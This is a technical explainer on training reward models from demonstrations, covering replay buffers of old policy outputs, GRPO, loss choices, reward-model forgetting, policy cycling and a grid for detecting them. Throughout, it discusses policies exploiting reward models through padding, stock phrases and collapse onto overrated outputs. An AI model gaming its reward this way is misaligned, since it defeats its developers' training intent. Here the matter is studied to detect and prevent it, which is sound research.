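# Replay buffers and historical negatives in training reward models from demonstrations

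## Training a reward model to tell demonstrations from model outputs

A replay buffer of historical negatives stores a language model's earlier responses as examples that a reward model should score low. Such buffers are useful when developers have examples of good responses but no human ratings or comparisons. The reward model then learns to give high scores to the good examples and low scores to the language model's outputs. Those scores become the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Because the language model's outputs change during training, developers have to decide which ones the reward model should keep training against.

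Terms vary between papers, so this section defines the ones it uses. The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *demonstration* is a response from an expert or a stronger model, used as a positive example. The *reward model* gives each response to a prompt a numerical score; papers also call it a discriminator, a critic or a judge. A *negative* is a policy output that the reward model is trained to score below demonstrations.

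### Why demonstrations are not enough

Developers usually use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward model. They adjust the policy to make each demonstration more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, identify this with behaviour cloning, the most direct form of imitation learning. A well-known weakness of this method is that the model is trained to continue the expert's text. When it later continues its own text, its mistakes lead to situations that training never covered.

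Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, describe a further difficulty with models that reason at length before answering. The demonstrations contain the expert's answer but not the reasoning, so the probability of that answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, which is impractical to compute. Rewarding the finished answer avoids this calculation, because the policy generates its own reasoning and only the answer needs a score.

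But demonstrations alone cannot train a scorer, because they are all positive examples. A model that only has to score them high can give every text the same high score, and a reward that is equal for all responses gives the policy no direction. The rule that Cai and colleagues derive for updating the reward model makes the gap visible:

change in reward model ∝ (average gradient of the score on demonstrations) − (average gradient of the score on policy answers)

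The first term raises the scores of expert answers, and the second lowers the scores of policy answers. Without the second term, training could raise the scores of all answers.

Human preference data provide the second term because every comparison includes a losing response. Here the policy generates the losing responses, so they need no annotation. However, responses are labeled by their source, so even a correct, well-written policy output counts as a negative. Sun and van der Schaar worry that the scorer will learn to recognize a demonstrator's choice of verbs or formatting instead of quality. They therefore replaced the demonstrations with outputs from a fine-tuned copy of the policy, so that positives and negatives came from closely related models. In their tests, this scorer chose better responses than scorers trained with the demonstrations themselves as positives. Most later work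 has kept demonstrations as the positives. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) does too, but its scorer uses only a small set of features of each response.

### One iteration of the loop

The training loop comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other: a generator that turns random noise into images, and a discriminator that estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Updates alternate between the two networks, which together are called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In the ideal case, training ends when the generator's distribution equals that of the data and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) applied the idea to control tasks,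 such as making a simulated humanoid walk. Their method, GAIL, replaces the generator with a policy and the real images with recorded expert behaviour. The task supplies no reward, so the policy learns from the discriminator's output.

Language models need the GAIL version of the idea. In a GAN, the discriminator's gradient passes through the image into the generator. Sampled text is discrete and offers no such path, so the score has to act as a reward. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, run each iteration in this order:

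1. Draw a batch of prompts, each with its demonstration.
2. Sample a group of responses to each prompt from the current policy. Ma and colleagues sample eight.
3. Pair these responses with the demonstration for the same prompt, and update the reward model to widen the gap between the demonstration's score and the response's.
4. Score the fresh responses with the updated reward model.
5. Update the policy so that the higher-scoring responses become more likely, then return to step 1.

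Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, reverse the order, updating the policy first and the reward model second. Both groups begin with a warm-up, one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations during which the reward model also starts training. When Ye and colleagues did not warm up the reward model, the final policy did slightly worse than plain supervised fine-tuning.

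Step 5 usually uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO takes a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the response's *advantage*, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. If four responses score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Advantages depend only on the order and relative spacing of scores within a group, so scores of 102, 104, 104 and 106 would give the same advantages, as would 20, 40, 40 and 60.

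Older methods train a second large network to estimate what reward to expect, while GRPO uses the average reward of the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this is why GRPO runs often sample far more responses per prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The update also penalizes the policy for moving too far from a reference copy.

### The two losses

Step 3 needs a loss, a number that training tries to make small. Write r⁺ for the score of a demonstration and r⁻ for the score of a negative. Write σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) for the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two losses are in common use:

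Binary cross-entropy: −log σ(r⁺) − log(1 − σ(r⁻))

Pairwise Bradley–Terry: −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

In both cases, training minimises the average loss over many prompts and responses. Cross-entropy treats the task as classification, with σ(r) as the predicted probability that a response is a demonstration, and penalises each response separately. The Bradley–Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, depends only on the difference between the two scores. If a demonstration scores 2 and a negative scores 1, the cross-entropy loss is about 1.44 and the Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.31. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but raises the cross-entropy loss to about 101, because the negative now has a predicted probability of almost 1 of being a demonstration.

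The Bradley–Terry loss suits GRPO because neither is affected by adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt. Ye and colleagues compared it with a cross-entropy loss, using a policy of 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. On held-out prompts from the training source, Bradley–Terry scored 48.9, cross-entropy 47.9, and supervised fine-tuning alone 47.5.

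That comparison is one ablation on one small model, and cross-entropy has since done well elsewhere. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with cross-entropy and used its probability, σ(r), as the policy's only reward for a validly formatted answer. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, their policy reached 94.9% accuracy on four-digit multiplication. A policy rewarded by an exact checker reached 93.8%, and the difference was within the margin of error. The choice of loss therefore probably matters less than the early comparison suggests, at least when the reward stays between 0 and 1 and the judge is capable enough.

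### What the ideal reward model computes

Suppose the negatives come from some distribution q(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the response. It could be the current policy, an old one or anything else. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the demonstrator would give response y. Ma and colleagues prove that the score that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is

r*(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] + c(x)

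where c(x) is a constant that may differ between prompts but is the same for all responses to one prompt. GRPO cancels it.

Their worked example has two possible responses, A and B. The demonstrator gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The negatives come from the policy, so q is the policy, which gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. A is the demonstration and B the negative with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the reverse happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The first case is 16 times as common as the second. The loss is smallest when the score gap equals the log of those odds, so A should score log 16 ≈ 2.77 above B. The formula gives the same answer, since log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16. The general proof applies this argument to every pair of responses and then checks that a single set of scores satisfies all the pairs at once.

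The gap changes with the policy, even when the demonstrations stay the same. If the policy shifts to an even split between A and B, the ideal gap falls to log 4 ≈ 1.39. When the policy matches the demonstrator, the gap is zero. If the policy overshoots and gives A nine times in ten, the gap becomes −0.81 and B scores higher. The ideal score therefore measures how much more or less common a response is in the demonstrations than among the negatives. It measures quality only indirectly, and only relative to a particular q.

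Cross-entropy gives the same result. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), and the logit of that probability is log(p/q). With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the logit has no added constant.

These results hold under idealized conditions. The proof for the pairwise loss assumes a finite set of responses, all with positive probability under both distributions, and a reward model that can represent any scores. A real reward model is a neural network that trains on a few hundred comparisons at a time, and many responses that the policy could produce will appear in none of those comparisons. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator does not need to be defined where both the data and the generator have zero probability. A neural network still outputs a number there, but the loss does not directly constrain it.

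### Why the negatives have to keep up with the policy

Training the policy against a frozen reward model is simpler than updating both, but when Ye and colleagues tried it, the policy drifted far from the demonstrator's style. They fine-tuned a policy on the demonstrations, trained a reward model for two epochs (full passes through the data) to tell the policy's outputs from the demonstrations, and then froze the reward model. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the demonstrator's answers averaged about 330 tokens on the test prompts. When the reward model kept training on current outputs, the policy stayed stable for thousands of steps.

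Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write credible research abstracts. The prompt didn't name a field, but the demonstrations were all biomedical. A frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to pick out the real abstract from a pair of one real and one generated, and its prompt stated that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about the toxic effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With a smaller judge that trained alongside the policy, nearly all the output was biomedical and it stayed varied. This comparison is less clean than the one by Ye and colleagues, because Haiku was only prompted and never trained on the task, but the pattern is the same. Optimisation finds responses that a fixed scorer overrates, and the scorer keeps overrating them because it is never updated.

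Frozen scorers work under lighter optimization pressure. Sun and van der Schaar never updated theirs and used it only to pick the best of several responses from a fine-tuned model. GPT-4 preferred the picks to the model's ordinary output in 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and 93% on helpfulness. Picking among samples can exploit only the scoring errors those samples happen to trigger, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy and can lead it to outputs that trigger new ones.

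Theory also supports drawing negatives from the current policy. The second term in Cai and colleagues' rule averages over answers from the policy that is optimal for the current reward, and the current policy is the closest available approximation to it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that a generator trained for long without updates to the discriminator may collapse onto a narrow set of outputs.

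New outputs therefore have to enter the set of negatives as the policy changes, but whether old ones should leave is a separate question. In the basic loop they do, because each update of the reward model uses only outputs from the current policy. This report calls that latest-only training. It trains the reward model on the policy's current faults, but the model may stop penalizing earlier faults, and the policy may then return to them. Keeping old outputs also has a drawback, because it changes q and therefore the reward.

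## How training on only the latest outputs can cause forgetting and cycling

When a reward model is trained on only the latest outputs, *failure modes* may return. These are recurring kinds of bad output, such as padding or a stock phrase, that can earn undeserved reward. The usual explanation is that the reward model forgets them, but a policy can also cycle back to them when the reward model forgets nothing.

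### Forgetting, cycling and rotation

Discussions of unstable adversarial training often run three things together:

- *Reward forgetting* happens in the reward model. It used to give a failure mode low scores and no longer does.
- *Cycling* happens in the policy. It returns to a failure mode it had abandoned, in a repeating sequence.
- *Rotation* happens between the two models. When each follows its own gradient, their parameters can circle an equilibrium (a point where neither gains by changing alone) without ever reaching it.

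Forgetting can occur without cycling, since a reward model may stop penalizing padding while the policy never produces padded outputs again. A policy can also cycle because of rotation, even when the reward model has lost no information. Historical negatives directly counter forgetting, but they don't necessarily stop a rotation.

### How an old failure could return

The forgetting explanation has four premises:

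1. When the policy abandons a failure mode, that mode leaves the negatives.
2. Its score is then free to drift up.
3. The policy can still produce it.
4. Once the score is high enough, optimization finds it again.

Because a language model samples its responses, a failure mode rarely disappears completely. If each iteration produces 1,000 responses, a failure that occurs in 1% of them still supplies about ten negatives per iteration. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses supplies about one negative every ten iterations, which may be too few to keep the reward model's score for it low. Even a small supply gives some protection, because if the score rises, the policy produces the failure more often, which adds more examples of it to the negatives. Whether the failure increases slightly or returns fully depends on how quickly the reward model reacts compared with the policy.

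The loss doesn't directly raise the score of a response that is absent from training, but the score can still rise because the reward model uses the same weights for every response. This forgetting is most likely when successive failures err in opposite directions. Suppose the policy pads its answers and the reward model learns to score shorter ones higher. The policy then overshoots, and its answers become too short. Now every negative is shorter than the demonstrations, so the reward model can separate them by rewarding length, and padded answers score well again. If the second failure had been a stock phrase, the reward model could have learned to penalize the phrase without changing its scores for length.

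A pretrained reward model with a small learning rate may forget little even when trained on only the latest outputs. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that most research on forgetting used fairly small models trained from scratch, and its conclusions may not apply to large pretrained ones. The literature review in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites several findings that pretrained models forget less than randomly initialized ones and larger models forget less than smaller ones.

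The learning rate also affects forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to use software tools with two training settings. The one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored about 1 percentage point lower on the new task but 9 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. Results for image classifiers are more mixed. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), lower learning rates reduced forgetting without eliminating it, although a very low rate with one optimizer preserved robustness.

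In these experiments, as in ordinary fine-tuning generally, nothing searched for the abilities that the model had lost. Reinforcement learning, however, pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, so a reward model could retain nearly everything it had learned and still be exploitable through the small part it had lost.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of missing data more directly. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons between the current policy's outputs, trained a reward model, and optimized a policy against it. A larger reward model stood in for human judges. Each round's reward model started from the same checkpoint, so gradual drift in its weights played no part. Reward models trained only on the latest comparisons gave somewhat worse policies than those trained on comparisons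 from all rounds, but the policies did not collapse. Sampling the same amount of data from all rounds gave only a slight gain over using the latest data, so most of the benefit of keeping everything may have come from having more data. The policy also restarted from its original checkpoint each round, so old failures had less opportunity to return than in a continuous run.

Reinforcement learning seems to preserve most of a model's earlier abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that it caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and attributed this mainly to the model training on its own samples. Joshi and colleagues dispute that explanation because well-tuned supervised fine-tuning also retained earlier abilities in their tests. Neither group studied failure modes such as padding answers, but a policy that keeps its old skills probably also keeps the ability to produce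 those failures.

The penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the policy (the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that it measures) could put old failures out of reach. Its strength varies a great deal. Wolf and colleagues subtracted the following amount from the reward:

β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference copy, and β = 0.0001. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to nearly 1 therefore costs about 0.0001 × 13.8 ≈ 0.0014 points of reward, which is hardly a barrier. A larger β would restrain the policy more, but it would also restrain improvement. And if the reference copy already pads its answers, the penalty pulls the policy back toward padding.

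Sampling is a more basic obstacle. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses the policy produces, and at 1,000 responses per iteration, a one-in-a-million response appears about once every 1,000 iterations. Some policies also lose the variety they would need to return to earlier behavior. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy instead of resetting it, over-optimized policies failed to recover, which is a different problem from cycling.

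For cycling to occur, the policy has to find the old failure again. GRPO can make this easier by turning a small scoring error into a large advantage. If seven responses in a group of eight have the same score and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, however small the gap. Scores normally vary more than this within a group, which weakens the effect. The old failure also has to outscore whatever else the policy produces. If a new shortcut scores higher, the policy will move to that one, and the run will show a series of different failures instead of a cycle.

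The argument is therefore plausible, but its conditions may not hold in a given run. Small learning rates and KL penalties do not always prevent the problem. Cai and colleagues used both with a pretrained critic and reported that the policy still cycled through exploits without a replay buffer.

### A constructed example

Suppose the policy can give four kinds of response. Three are shortcuts, A, B and C, with starting scores of 3, 2.5 and 2. The fourth is the good answer, G, which always scores 1 because the reward model cannot distinguish it from the demonstrations. In every round, the policy switches entirely to the response with the highest score, and the reward model then trains on its negatives. A shortcut scores 4 points below its starting score while it is among the negatives, and returns to its starting score when it leaves them.

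The table shows the scores of A, B, C and G at the start of each round.

| Round | Latest-only: A, B, C, G | Policy chooses | All old negatives kept: A, B, C, G | Policy chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2.5, 2, 1 | A | 3, 2.5, 2, 1 | A |
| 2 | −1, 2.5, 2, 1 | B | −1, 2.5, 2, 1 | B |
| 3 | 3, −1.5, 2, 1 | A | −1, −1.5, 2, 1 | C |
| 4 | −1, 2.5, 2, 1 | B | −1, −1.5, −2, 1 | G |

When trained on only the latest outputs, the policy alternates between A and B forever. It never reaches G or exposes C, because A or B always scores higher. If training keeps all the old negatives, the policy tries the shortcuts one by one, then reaches G and stays there.

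The cycle depends on lowered scores recovering. If they stayed down, latest-only training would also produce A, B, C, G, and a buffer would add nothing. Slow recovery only delays the return to earlier answers. If scores rose by 0.6 points per round, the policy would produce A, B, C, G, G, A, reaching the good answer, G, before returning to A.

Replay works here only because the reward model cannot identify G as the policy's output. If it could, G's score would fall to −3 once G joined the negatives, and the policy would return to A, whose score of −1 would then be the highest. This is a real risk because the training labels depend only on a response's source.

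Replay also depends on the penalty staying at full strength when a shortcut makes up only part of the negatives. After three rounds, A, B and C each make up a third of the stored outputs. If the penalty shrank in proportion, A would score 3 − 4/3 ≈ 1.67, which is above G, and the policy would return to A.

Real policies mix responses instead of switching all at once. If penalties are proportional and training uses only the latest outputs, a policy could settle on 46% A, 33% B and 21% C, with all three scoring about 1.17. This would avoid forgetting and cycling, but the policy would still never give the good answer.

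### The forgetting explanation in image generation

The idea that discriminators forget comes from research on GANs, where two groups proposed it independently in 2018. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, started from the common observation that a generator often collapses onto one small part of the data, moves to another part when the discriminator catches up, and later returns to the first. This return is puzzling because the discriminator had once recognized those early outputs well enough to drive the generator away.

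Liang and colleagues pointed to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills abruptly while learning new ones. They drew on continual learning, the study of networks that learn a series of tasks, and treated each version of the generator as a new task for the discriminator. The discriminator usually sees only the latest version's outputs, and the generator changes specifically in ways that make the discriminator fail.

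Liang and colleagues trained a GAN on images of handwritten digits and saved sets of 70,000 generated images at regular intervals. They then trained a fresh discriminator on one set after another, without returning to earlier sets. With each new set, its accuracy on the previous one dropped steeply. This shows that a discriminator can forget, but the test was harsher than normal training because the discriminator trained to convergence on each set. In a GAN, it takes only a few steps before the generator changes again. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is not typical.

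They used a penalty called elastic weight consolidation (EWC) rather than replay. EWC discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for recognizing earlier outputs. In one test, the data were points from eight clusters arranged in a circle, and a perfect match scored about 7.87. An ordinary GAN averaged 2.84 over ten runs, and the best version with EWC alone averaged 7.67. For a GAN that writes image captions, EWC raised the score from 0.567 to 0.594 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions in four-word sequences. The captions also became more similar to one another.

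These gains may have come partly from restraining the discriminator in general, so they do not prove that forgetting was the cause. In the test with eight clusters, a simple penalty that pulled the discriminator's weights toward zero raised the average score to 5.97, about two-thirds of the improvement from EWC, even though it stores nothing about earlier generators. That fraction is rough because the results varied widely between runs.

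Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, looked for forgetting during ordinary GAN training. They also used eight clusters in a circle. Their generator collapsed onto a small region and then moved around the circle indefinitely. At iteration 3,500, the discriminator classified the generator's points from iteration 3,000 as real. In a run on handwritten digits, they tracked the discriminator's scores from iteration 10,000 to 200,000 for a fixed set of old generated images. The score of a single image kept swinging between high and low.

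This is better evidence of forgetting than a rise and fall in the generator's performance, because the images stayed the same while their scores changed. But the effect depended on the networks and the data. The digit experiment used simple fully connected networks and an optimizer without momentum. There was less forgetting on photographs of faces with a convolutional network, which is better suited to images. On CIFAR-10, a more varied set of small images, even a convolutional network failed to settle. Thanh-Tung and Tran also found that momentum, which carries gradient information from earlier steps into the current update, made the discriminator more stable on the eight clusters.

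### Rotation in the Dirac-GAN

The simplest demonstration of rotation has only two parameters. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, called it the Dirac-GAN. The demonstration is always the number 0, and the policy always outputs the number θ. The reward model gives any number x the score ψx, so it is a straight line with slope ψ. (The signs below are the reverse of theirs, so that higher scores are better.)

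The reward model tries to score the demonstration above the output. It therefore maximizes ψ · 0 − ψθ = −ψθ. The derivative of this with respect to ψ is −θ, so following the gradient gives

dψ/dt = −θ

The policy tries to raise the score of its own output, ψθ. The derivative with respect to θ is ψ, so

dθ/dt = ψ

Both rates of change are zero only when θ = 0 and ψ = 0. At that point, the policy matches the demonstration and the reward model gives every number the same score. To see whether training gets there, take the squared distance from this point, θ² + ψ², and differentiate it:

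d/dt (θ² + ψ²) = 2θψ + 2ψ(−θ) = 0

The distance from the equilibrium never changes, so training circles it. If training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the solution is θ = cos t and ψ = −sin t. The output is too high at first, so the reward model's slope becomes negative and the policy moves down. When the output reaches 0, the correct value, the slope is at its steepest, −1. The policy therefore keeps moving until it reaches −1, where the slope is back to zero. The slope then turns positive, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

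If both models update at the same time with a learning rate of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 37% on every lap of 63 steps. A lower learning rate slows this outward spiral but does not reverse it. If the models take turns updating, they circle the equilibrium in stable loops, as Mescheder and colleagues found in simulation.

The reward model's slope at any time is its starting slope minus the sum of all the policy's outputs so far, so it has not forgotten anything. It overshoots because earlier outputs still affect it after the policy has corrected the error. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a more general result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player chooses a strategy according to the total payoff that each option would have earned so far. If the equilibrium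 requires both players to randomize among all their options, as in matching pennies, play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. The players' average strategies do approach the equilibrium, which is also the idea behind fictitious play.

The choice of loss affects the rotation. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved that training can also fail to converge with a loss that compares real and generated images in pairs, as the Bradley–Terry loss does. In *Understanding and Stabilizing GANs' Training Dynamics using Control Theory*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) found that cross-entropy damps the rotation when they placed the real data point away from zero. Cross-entropy penalizes each score separately, so it pulls the slope back toward zero, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not do. Even so, Xu and colleagues classify full-sized GANs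 with cross-entropy as unstable.

Pulling the reward model's slope ψ directly toward zero would also damp the rotation. Subtracting γψ from the slope's rate of change makes the squared distance from equilibrium shrink at a rate of 2γψ². Gradient penalties have this effect in the Dirac-GAN, and the same damping may explain why a plain weight penalty did so well in the experiment by Liang and colleagues.

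It is unclear how far the toy example applies to language models. Mescheder and colleagues note that this instability arises when the data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible outputs, and that earlier work proved convergence near the equilibrium for more spread-out data. Their proofs also rely on a direct gradient from the discriminator to the generator, which language models lack.

### Adding one old point

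Replay cannot stop the rotation while the reward model is a straight line. A line has no peak, so it cannot give 0 a higher score than the numbers on both sides. Replaying slightly older outputs even turns the circle into an outward spiral, because the slope then responds later to the policy's current position.

Thanh-Tung and Tran therefore gave the reward model a small hidden layer so that it could form a peak, but they showed that training against the current output alone still favors a score that only rises or only falls. If the output is to the right of 0, the best reward model gives high scores to everything on the left, including places the policy has already been. In their simulation, the policy went back and forth around 0. When they added one old output on the left to the negatives, the reward model had a peak at 0 by iteration 10, and the policy settled there. Small fluctuations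 remained because of the large learning rate.

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, training on only the latest output can favor a reward model that penalizes outputs on just one side of the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration is at 0, the latest output is at 1, and the reward model has two hidden units, each of which can lower the score by 1 point for every unit of distance on one side of 0. If both hidden units act on the right, the latest output scores −2 and the demonstration scores 0, for a loss of 0.13, but any output on the left also scores 0. If they act on opposite sides, the score peaks at the demonstration, but the latest output scores −1 and the loss is higher, at 0.31.

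Adding an old output at −1 and averaging the two losses makes the peak the better choice. With both units on the right, the old output scores 0, the same as the demonstration, and the average loss rises to 0.41. With the peak, both outputs score −1 and the average loss stays at 0.31. The peak also leads the policy to 0 from either side.

The old point works here because it lies on the opposite side from the current one and the reward model is flexible enough to penalize both. Thanh-Tung and Tran considered stored outputs inefficient for complex data, because the number of samples needed to describe a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. They preferred gradient penalties. Their objection is weaker if a reward model can learn to recognize a failure mode from a few examples, because a buffer then doesn't have to describe everything that earlier policies produced.

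## Detecting forgetting and cycling during a training run

Ordinary training curves don't directly show forgetting or cycling, because they plot only the reward and the reward model's accuracy on current outputs. To detect these problems, developers have to save old outputs and old reward models and test them against each other.

### Building the grid

The procedure has six steps:

1. Before training starts, set aside a few hundred prompts with their demonstrations, and train neither model on them.
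2. At regular intervals, sample a response to each of these prompts from the current policy. Save the responses together with a copy of the reward model, called a *checkpoint*.
3. Score every saved set of responses with every checkpoint.
4. For each combination, calculate the accuracy, which is the share of prompts where the demonstration scores higher than the response. Guessing would give 50%.
5. Put the results in a grid, with one row per checkpoint and one column per set of responses. If later checkpoints are less accurate on an old set, the reward model is forgetting it.
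6. Count how many responses in each set contain each known failure mode. If one disappears and later comes back, the policy may be cycling.

Developers can add a row whenever they save a checkpoint instead of waiting until training ends. The scoring takes a modest amount of compute. With 20 checkpoints and 200 prompts, the full grid needs 80,000 response scores. The largest run by Bou and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per step, so its judge scored about that many in 78 steps.

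Accuracy is more useful here than the average score because, under the Bradley–Terry loss, all the scores can drift up or down together between checkpoints without changing the reward model's rankings. Including demonstrations also reveals when the reward model scores everything low.

Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, built a grid like this from 20 generators and 20 discriminators saved during one GAN run. They wanted to measure the generator's progress, and found they could still rate the generators well without pairing checkpoints from distant parts of the run. A search for forgetting needs those distant pairings, because it depends on testing late discriminators on early generators.

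A reward model can lose its ability to detect a rare failure mode with little change in its average accuracy. Suppose 5% of the responses in an old set are padded, and the model's accuracy on those falls from 90% to 10%. This lowers its accuracy on the whole set by only 4 percentage points. Developers should therefore also calculate accuracy separately for each known failure mode.

### A worked example

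This example uses invented numbers and has four rounds of training. In each round, the policy learns from the current reward model and produces responses with one main fault. The reward model then trains only on those responses. The table shows the reward model's accuracy after each round.

| Reward model after | Round 1 responses (padded) | Round 2 responses (stock phrase) | Round 3 responses (too short) | Round 4 responses (padded) |
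|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 90% | 55% | 40% | 89% |
| Round 2 | 86% | 88% | 52% | 84% |
| Round 3 | 57% | 83% | 86% | 55% |
| Round 4 | 88% | 80% | 61% | 85% |

Forgetting appears as a drop in accuracy on the round 1 responses, from 90% at the start to 57% after round 3, when the reward model trained only on short responses and began to reward length. Accuracy on the stock phrase falls much less, from 88% to 80%, because the phrase is largely unrelated to length.

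In the last column, the round 3 reward model is only 55% accurate on the round 4 responses, so padded responses scored well again. The reward models from rounds 1 and 2 are 89% and 84% accurate on the same responses and would have caught the padding. When an old checkpoint detects a fault that the latest one doesn't, the fault has probably occurred before. This comparison works even if nobody has identified the failure mode, and reading the responses may show what it is.

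A reward model can have low accuracy on a failure without having forgotten it. For example, the round 1 model is only 55% accurate on the stock phrase, a failure it had never trained on.

### ColdGANs: a partial grid for text

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) measured part of such a grid in *ColdGANs* for a language model that summarized text. They trained several discriminators to tell human summaries from generated ones and recorded the average probability each assigned to different kinds of text being human-written. The older outputs came from a copy of the generator saved one epoch earlier.

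The discriminators also differed in the *temperature* of the samples they trained on. Temperature controls how random a language model's sampling is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, at 1 it samples from its own probabilities, and at infinity it picks every token with equal probability.

| Discriminator trained on | Human text | Current, temp. 0 | Current, temp. 1 | Random tokens | Older, temp. 0 | Older, temp. 1 |
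|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Random tokens | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

A perfect discriminator would give 1 for human text and 0 for everything else. The discriminator trained at temperature 1 gave current outputs 0.23 and older ones 0.31, so it was slightly worse at recognizing the older ones. The gaps in the other relevant comparisons were similar, between 0.08 and 0.12. The discriminators still rated the older outputs far below human text.

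Temperature had a much larger effect. The same discriminator gave current outputs a score of 0.76 when the generator sampled them at temperature 0, almost as high as its score for human text. If developers save sets sampled at different temperatures, the difference could look like severe forgetting. Every set in the grid should therefore use the same sampling settings as training.

The gap between current and older outputs is also weak evidence of forgetting. As Scialom and colleagues describe the experiment, each discriminator trained on samples from a fixed generator, so it may never have seen the older outputs. To show forgetting, they would have needed an earlier discriminator that recognized those outputs better.

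Scialom and colleagues connected the gap to the oscillations seen in GANs and added a replay buffer of outputs from recent training steps. They replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples with samples from the buffer. They chose 1% because earlier continual learning research had found that this much replay was enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

A further experiment removed the buffer from the paper's best setup, which used a 60-million-parameter model. The scores below measure overlap with human-written text, and higher is better.

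| Task and measure | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions, BLEU-1 | 48.50 | 48.93 |
| Writing questions, BLEU-4 | 20.55 | 20.52 |
| Summarizing, ROUGE-1 | 42.54 | 42.34 |
| Summarizing, ROUGE-L | 40.61 | 40.44 |
| Summarizing, BLEU-4 | 16.86 | 16.72 |

The differences are tiny, and one of them favors the version without replay. Across ten runs with replay, the average BLEU-4 score had a standard deviation of just under 0.09, so a difference of 0.03 is well within the noise and one of 0.14 could easily be chance. Sampling mattered far more, since an ordinary GAN that sampled at temperature 1 scored only 13.23 on BLEU-4 for summaries. The ablation therefore gives little reason to think that replay helped, although a replay share of only 1% is a weak test. The ablation also compared only text quality, so it doesn't show whether the buffer made the discriminator better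 at recognizing old outputs.

### Rewards that fit only the current policy

In robot control, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) found much stronger forgetting in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. They argue that a GAIL discriminator gives reliable rewards only to policies similar to the one it last trained against. By the end of training it has learned to separate a skilled policy from the expert and may no longer recognize a clumsy one.

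To test this, they trained a policy with GAIL to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a second policy with the task's true reward and saved its behavior at every iteration, which gave them examples of known quality, ranging from poor to skilled. They then tested every saved discriminator on all these examples.

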